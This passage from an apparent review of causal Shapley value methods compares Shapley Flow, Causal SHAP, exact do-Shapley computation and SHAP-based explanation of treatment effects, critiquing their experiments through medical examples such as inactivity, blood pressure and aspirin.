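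Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow on 9,932 people from NHANES I, using a causal graph they call an oversimplification. For linear models, Shapley Flow reproduced every direct and indirect effect without error. Marginal SHAP gave correct values only for direct effects, and asymmetric Shapley values were incorrect for both. This confirms that the algorithm works, but it doesn't show that the graph is correct, because the correct answers were derived from the same graph.

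One example from their boosted survival model compares a 40-year-old with a background person aged 35. Age had a marginal value of 0.1 and an asymmetric value of 0.16, which includes its effect through blood pressure. The conditional value was −0.26, as if being older protected this person. Because the person had low serum magnesium, their expected age under the conditional rule was above 40, so revealing the true age lowered the prediction.

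### Learning the graph from the data

All these methods need someone to supply the graph. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to learn it from the data in four steps:

1. The PC algorithm tests which features are independent once others are held fixed, and uses the results to draw as much of the graph as it can.
2. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each arrow by regression. Multiplying the strengths along each path and adding up the paths gives each feature's total effect on the outcome, Wᵢ.
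3. The program calculates causal Shapley values and multiplies each one by |Wᵢ| / Σ |Wⱼ|.
4. It rescales the results so that they add up to the gap between the prediction and the average.

The weighting in the third step is hard to justify, because the causal value function already accounts for the graph. The weights also depend on the units of measurement. In the inactivity example, W is 0.2 for inactivity and 0.02 for each mmHg of blood pressure, so inactivity gets 0.091 of the 0.1 to be explained. If the researchers recorded blood pressure in units of 10 mmHg, the two weights would be equal and inactivity would get 0.05.

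Rescaling can break consistency, although Ng and colleagues, who prove consistency for the values before rescaling, say it's easy to see that it holds afterwards. Suppose that two independent features contribute −40 and +40 to a prediction and have causal weights of ¼ and ¾. The prediction equals the average, so both final values are 0. If the model changes so that the first feature contributes −20 in every combination, the weighted values are −5 and 30. The final values have to add up to 20, so rescaling changes them to −4 and 24. The first feature's contribution has risen, but its attribution has fallen from 0 to −4.

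In the first experiment, simulated lung cancer risk depended on smoking and stress, which also determined how much coffee people drank. Causal SHAP and Shapley Flow both gave coffee exactly zero, while a standard sampling version of SHAP gave it 1.95. Causal SHAP gives coffee zero whenever the PC algorithm finds no path from coffee to cancer, even if the model relies heavily on coffee, so the method could hide a fault from someone auditing the model.

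In the second experiment, diet and sleep affected cardiovascular risk through body mass index. Causal SHAP had the smallest overall error for diet and sleep, but it gave sleep a value of 2.24 when the reference value was 3.64. The reference values came from running ordinary SHAP on a smaller set of features, so they weren't the true effects.

The results on real patients are weaker. Ng and colleagues added features to a model in order of importance and measured how well it classified people with irritable bowel syndrome or colorectal cancer. Causal SHAP had the highest average AUC for both diseases, but its lead over the next method was less than 0.001, while results varied by about 0.02 between runs. The test also measures how well features predict the disease, not whether they cause it.

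The PC algorithm assumes there are no hidden common causes. Even when that's true, several graphs may fit the data equally well. In the inactivity example, the independence tests can't determine the direction of the arrow between inactivity and blood pressure. Causal SHAP averages the possible effects, here 0.2 and 0, so its estimate is wrong whichever direction is correct.

### Exact values for the outcome itself

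Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, explain the real outcome Y instead of a model's prediction:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

They save time by finding equivalent interventions. Once blood pressure is set, setting inactivity has no further effect on disease, so the four possible sets of features need only three calculations. If 20 features formed a single chain leading to the disease, 21 calculations would replace more than a million. When every feature affects the outcome directly, this saves no time.

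In 156 public datasets, the number of distinct interventions was often far below the maximum. When the program had time to evaluate every distinct intervention, only rounding error remained, while standard sampling methods were still inexact with twice as many evaluations. Witter and colleagues learned the graphs from the data and treated them as correct, so the experiment tests the calculation, not the causal conclusions.

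They also prove that do-Shapley values can be estimated from observational data and a graph, without further assumptions, if and only if the effect of setting each feature on its own can be estimated this way. Researchers can use this as a quick check before they start. In the aspirin example, a graph that included the unrecorded assessment would fail the check, but a causal Shapley value for the prediction model would still be +2.7.

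### Why not estimate the effect directly?

Anyone who trusts a causal graph enough to use these methods could estimate the total effect of inactivity directly, for example by standardisation or double machine learning, and get 0.2. To recover 0.2 from the causal Shapley value of 0.05, they would have to double the value to get the contrast, then double the result to undo the split with blood pressure. If weight were also in the model, they would have to triple the result in the second step instead. The theorem by Witter and colleagues strengthens this objection, because anyone who can estimate do-Shapley values for the outcome must already be able to estimate the effect of setting each feature on its own.

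Wang and colleagues reply that researchers can use a graph to answer one specific question about an intervention, but that summarising many such answers is a separate problem. They add that ordinary SHAP also assumes a graph in which the features don't affect each other, so drawing a better one only makes the assumptions explicit.

Their reply is convincing when the task is to explain one person's prediction. An inactive patient with a blood pressure of 140 has a log hazard 0.3 above average. Compared with the average, inactivity accounts for 0.1 and blood pressure for 0.3, which add up to 0.4 and so exceed the difference to be explained. The asymmetric values are 0.1 for inactivity and 0.2 for blood pressure. The 0.2 is the contribution from this patient's pressure being higher than is typical of inactive people. A doctor might find that informative, and the total effect alone doesn't provide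 it. But the causal values for the same patient and graph are 0.05 and 0.25, and the graph doesn't determine which division is right.

The objection holds when the goal is to choose an intervention. A patient who asks how much becoming active would help needs the total effect, which is a reduction of 0.2, rather than 0.05 or 0.1.

Researchers who can't draw a full graph may still be able to identify direct causes. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) study the average change in a prediction when one yes-or-no feature switches from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. They prove that only direct causes have a nonzero average if the model is perfect, there are no hidden variables, no feature is a consequence of the outcome, and the data reflect every link in the true graph. The method would give inactivity a value of zero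 because inactivity acts only through blood pressure. Hidden variables can produce false positives.

### Using SHAP to explain treatment effects

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, estimating causal effects first and then using SHAP to explain why they differ between people. The quantity to explain is the *conditional average treatment effect*:

τ(x) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x ]

Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's outcomes with and without the treatment. The treatment is no longer a feature. In the aspirin example, τ is −5 percentage points for high-risk people and −1 for low-risk people, with an average of −3. The doctors' assessment therefore has a SHAP value of −2 in high-risk people and +2 in low-risk people. Whether aspirin works is answered by the average of −3, which a SHAP bar chart leaves out.

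*Overview and Practical Recommendations on Using Shapley Values for Identifying Predictive Biomarkers* (Svensson, Hermansson and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for drug research. An ordinary SHAP ranking of a risk model can't separate what that field calls "predictive" biomarkers, which indicate who will benefit from a treatment, from "prognostic" ones, which forecast the outcome whether or not the patient is treated.

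Many methods for estimating τ combine several models, so applying SHAP to them directly is difficult. Svensson and colleagues therefore train one more model to predict the estimated effects from the patients' characteristics, and calculate that model's SHAP values. This works with any method of estimating the effects and saves computing time when there are many features. However, any errors in the estimated effects carry over to the SHAP values, including errors from confounding if the patients weren't randomised.

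Sechidis, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, compared SHAP with permutation importance for finding such biomarkers, using 500 simulated datasets per setting. SHAP with a random forest tended to favour continuous biomarkers over categorical ones, a bias the researchers attribute to the forest. Permutation importance found the right biomarker more often when biomarkers interacted, but the two approaches were otherwise similar. Permutation importance used a different type of forest, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to SHAP.
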